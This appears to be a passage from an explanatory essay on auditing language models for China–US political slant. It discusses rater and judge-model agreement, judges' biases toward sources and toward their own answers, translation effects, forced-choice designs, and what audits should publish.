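A rubric can also measure slant in only one direction. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) used GPT-4o to rate answers for Chinese state propaganda and for hostility to the United States. An audit with only those two scales would miss a pro-US slant.

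The choice of human raters also introduces a point of view. In *Jury Duty*, Lee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested this with questions of taste about 626 images of food, clothing and buildings. Five American raters agreed well with one another, as did five Chinese raters (0.86 and 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement). But the correlation between the two groups' average scores was −0.12, so a judge model that matched one group closely would have matched the other badly. This is an extreme case, because the researchers chose many of the items to divide the groups. They recommend reporting a judge's agreement with each group separately. An audit of national slant should do this with raters from the countries concerned.

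### Can judge models replace human raters?

Human raters can follow an argument and notice framing, but they are slow and often disagree about framing, as the experts did in the study of Qwen's four generations. Judge models can score thousands of answers, but their usefulness depends on how closely their scores match those of human raters.

Two human annotators scored 50 of Abboud and colleagues' answer pairs without seeing the judge models' scores. The researchers had picked half of the pairs at random and half because they were likely to cause disagreement. Guey and colleagues needed a judge for only 1,505 free-text answers, since most answers matched one of the options. They compared an American judge model with a Chinese one, and then with a human on 150 hard cases. *PoliticsBench* (2026), a test of political values, used three American judge models with different political leanings.

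The table gives the agreement as kappa, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce.

| Source | Raters compared | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Abboud and colleagues, random pairs | Two humans | 0.81 |
| Abboud and colleagues, random pairs | Claude and the humans | 0.69 |
| Abboud and colleagues, random pairs | GLM-4.7 (Chinese) and the humans | 0.66 |
| Guey and colleagues, hard cases | GPT-4o-mini and a human | 0.75 |
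| Guey and colleagues, all free text | GPT-4o-mini and a Chinese judge | 0.89 |
| *PoliticsBench* | Three American judges | 0.84–0.91 |

Judge models did fairly well on ordinary cases, but when the difficult pairs were included, Claude's agreement with the humans fell to 0.50 and GLM's to 0.33. The humans still agreed with each other at 0.75. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) also tested hard cases, using 100 answers from the condition in which its three judges agreed least. The judges' average score correlated at 0.63 with the human average, explaining only about 39 per cent of the variation. Judge models are therefore safer for comparing averages over many answers than for deciding whether one answer is slanted.

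A small set of human scores can correct an estimate based on many machine scores. Suppose a judge model rates the Chinese answer as more favourable in 70 per cent of all pairs. In a random sample that people have also scored, the judge does so in 72 per cent of pairs and the people in 66 per cent. The judge's figure is 6 points too high in the sample, so the corrected estimate for all the pairs is 64 per cent. Waight and colleagues used a more general version of this method, taking the majority vote of three research assistants as the human score, and their estimates barely changed. The method treats the human scores as the standard, so any slant in those scores carries over to the corrected estimate.

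### Do judge models have national slants?

Language models can be biased judges, especially when they are told who wrote a text. The University of Zurich describes an experiment in which four models, including China's DeepSeek, made 192,000 assessments of texts. The models agreed more than 90 per cent of the time when they were given no information about the source. When the researchers attributed the same texts to invented sources, agreement dropped sharply, and all four models showed a strong bias against Chinese sources. A panel of models from different countries would not have corrected this, because DeepSeek had the same bias as the others.

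Even when an auditor hides the developer's name, the judge can still react to an answer's political content. In *Attempting to Quantify Chinese Bias in Open Source LLMs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the judge model gave Mistral's answer about Taiwanese universities a higher bias score because of its "pro-Taiwan/anti-CCP narrative". The post describes this as inconsistent with the judge's instructions.

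Abboud and colleagues hid the countries' names from their judge, and its scores for how unevenly a model treated two countries hardly changed. But in the smaller check described earlier, hiding the names removed most of the apparent preference for the United States over China. The judge was much more reliable at measuring the size of a slant than its direction.

Judges also differ in strictness, as human coders do. GLM-4.7's bias scores were 1.5 to 2.2 points out of 15 higher than Claude's for every model, yet the two judges ranked the models almost identically (a correlation of 0.93). Auditors can therefore trust the ranking more than either judge's absolute scores, and they shouldn't compare one model's score from Claude with another's from GLM. Differences in strictness can even look like a cultural preference. The judges in Lee and colleagues' study seldom used the bottom of the scale,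 so their scores for the disputed Chinese images were closer to those of the more generous Chinese raters. American and Chinese judges both did this, and a judge's origin made a difference of only about 0.1 on a five-point scale.

Close agreement among judges doesn't make a panel neutral. *PoliticsBench* gave its judges three control answers, and they scored the left-leaning one at +50, the right-leaning one at −62 and the balanced one at +16. The judges agreed closely, but they all scored the balanced answer as left-leaning. An audit of national slant could easily run a similar check with control answers written for and against each government.

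Judge models may also favour their own answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared how each judge ranked its own medical answers with how other judges ranked them. Every judge ranked its own answers higher than the others did, even when authorship was hidden, and also favoured answers from related models. *UDA* (2025) reports self-preference from −38 to +90 per cent on one set of general questions, so some judges scored their own answers too harshly.

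Those tests concern the quality of answers. A judge that rates answers in its own style as better won't necessarily score them as more favourable to China. In Waight and colleagues' main comparison, both answers come from the same model, so a general preference for that model's work cancels out. Such a preference could still matter when an audit ranks different models, and the simplest precaution is to drop any judge from the same company as a model under test.

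Panels of mixed origin help with differences in strictness and with self-preference, but not with a slant that all the judges share. The mix also has to be balanced. The panel for *Model Audit* has five American judges and one Chinese judge, so its average mostly reflects the American ones. Publishing the American and Chinese judges' results separately would show whether they disagree.

### Scoring and translating across languages

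The same judge can score an answer differently depending on its language. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that models' verdicts in European languages were more consistent with their English verdicts than those in Arabic or Telugu were. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review, cites an average agreement across languages of only about 0.3. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) found that the choice of judge was a major source of variation across 1.07 million scores in 27 languages. Taking a vote among verdicts in several languages isn't a dependable remedy, since such votes did substantially worse than a single judge on two of the tests in *When Languages Disagree* (2026).

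Most of this evidence comes from tasks such as summarising and answering questions, not from politics. Even so, an auditor shouldn't have a judge score Chinese answers in Chinese and English answers in English and then subtract one score from the other, because part of the gap could come from the judge.

Waight and colleagues avoided this by showing each pair of answers once in English and once in Chinese, so each answer was the translated one half the time. Suppose the Chinese answer is more favourable by d, and translation makes any text more favourable by t. The gap is d + t when both answers appear in English and d − t when both appear in Chinese, so the average is d. This works only if translation has the same effect in both directions, so it would fail if the translator softened Chinese slogans but left English criticism as it was.

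For the study of 37 countries, researchers also tested the translator, GPT-4o, by having it translate 108 questions into each language and back. They used a program to compare the results with the originals and excluded languages that did badly. This test catches garbled text, but it can miss a politically loaded term that is translated back into a neutral one. It also covered only the questions, not the answers. Bilingual readers should check a sample of answers, particularly official phrases and names for disputed places.

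Translating the questions can also create a gap. Guey and colleagues added Portuguese as a control, since neither government uses it. Switching from English to Mandarin moved the models' average 0.84 points towards China, while switching to Portuguese moved it only 0.12. Merely leaving English therefore can't explain most of the Mandarin shift, though a flaw in the Mandarin translation still could.

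### Forced choices and free text

Forced choices remove much of the scorer's discretion. Salnikov and colleagues made models pick from a fixed list, in a format that a program could count, so nobody had to interpret an essay. But some models tend to agree with whatever they read, which can look like a political opinion.

Guey and colleagues corrected for this by asking each question in two opposite forms. One statement said that an American commitment to defend Taiwan would do more to preserve stability than to undermine it, and the other said the reverse. They flipped the sign of the score for the second statement and took the average:

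net lean = (score on the statement + flipped score on its reverse) / 2

A model that agrees with both statements scores +1 and −1, which average to a net lean of 0. A model that agrees with the first and disagrees with the second scores +1 both times, so its net lean is +1. Mistral agreed with statements more readily than any other model, but its net lean was only +0.05. Qwen's was −0.73, a clear lean towards China.

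The method doesn't show what a user would read. The models had four options with no middle one, and choosing "agree" or "disagree" can't reveal omissions or loaded words. Vals AI also found that forcing yes-or-no answers changed its results. An audit of what users see should use free text as its main measure and forced choices to check the scoring.

Another weakness of survey-style questions is that models may recognise them as a test and answer accordingly. Chalkidis (2026), in *Templated or fully synthetic?*, had people and models rank prompts by how likely a real user was to have typed them. The prompts came from chat logs, from templates such as "What is your opinion on [X]?", or from a language model that had seen real examples. People ranked templated prompts first 14.5 percentage points less often than the kind most often ranked first. For models the gap was 29.5 points, so the templates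 were more obvious to them.

Chalkidis found that templated and model-written prompts gave different estimates of the same model's stance, most visibly when the user was meant to sound neutral. The templated prompts exaggerated the model's lean in the direction of the words inserted into the template. The study did not show that models change their answers when they recognise a test. Model-written prompts are more realistic, but the model that writes them could add its own slant, so both sides should review them. Real questions avoid that problem but cover subjects unevenly. The chat logs contained only four questions about the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran.

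### What an audit should publish

A critic in Beijing may reject Ozerov's liberal-democratic rubric, and a critic in Washington may reject one written in Beijing. Either could still use the other's data if the audit published enough to redo the scoring:

- every question and standing instruction, with the model version, settings, access route and date
- every answer in full, in its original language and in translation
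- refusals, rejected premises and mixed answers as separate labels
- the rubric, the exact instructions to the judge models, and the control answers
- each rater's and judge's individual scores, with the raters' countries and relevant background
- the code that turns these scores into the final figures

The full answers matter most because a critic can't recover them from an average, and may be unable to collect them again once a company retires a commercial model.

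Several teams already publish much of this. Abboud and colleagues provide the models' answers, the judges' assessments, the human scores, and the plans for two of their checks, which they wrote before collecting the data. Chalkidis has released the prompts, answers and stance scores. Waight and colleagues' archive contains code and processed data but not the full news articles, because they don't own the copyright. Their website also gives the setting that puts refusals back into the analysis.

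With these files, the critic in Beijing could replace the liberal-democratic rubric with one based on the white paper's tests of democracy, recruit Chinese raters and recalculate the ranking. But rescoring can't fix a one-sided list of questions, so auditors should also publish how they chose their questions and which ones they rejected. The critic could then add the missing questions and put them to the same models while they are still available.
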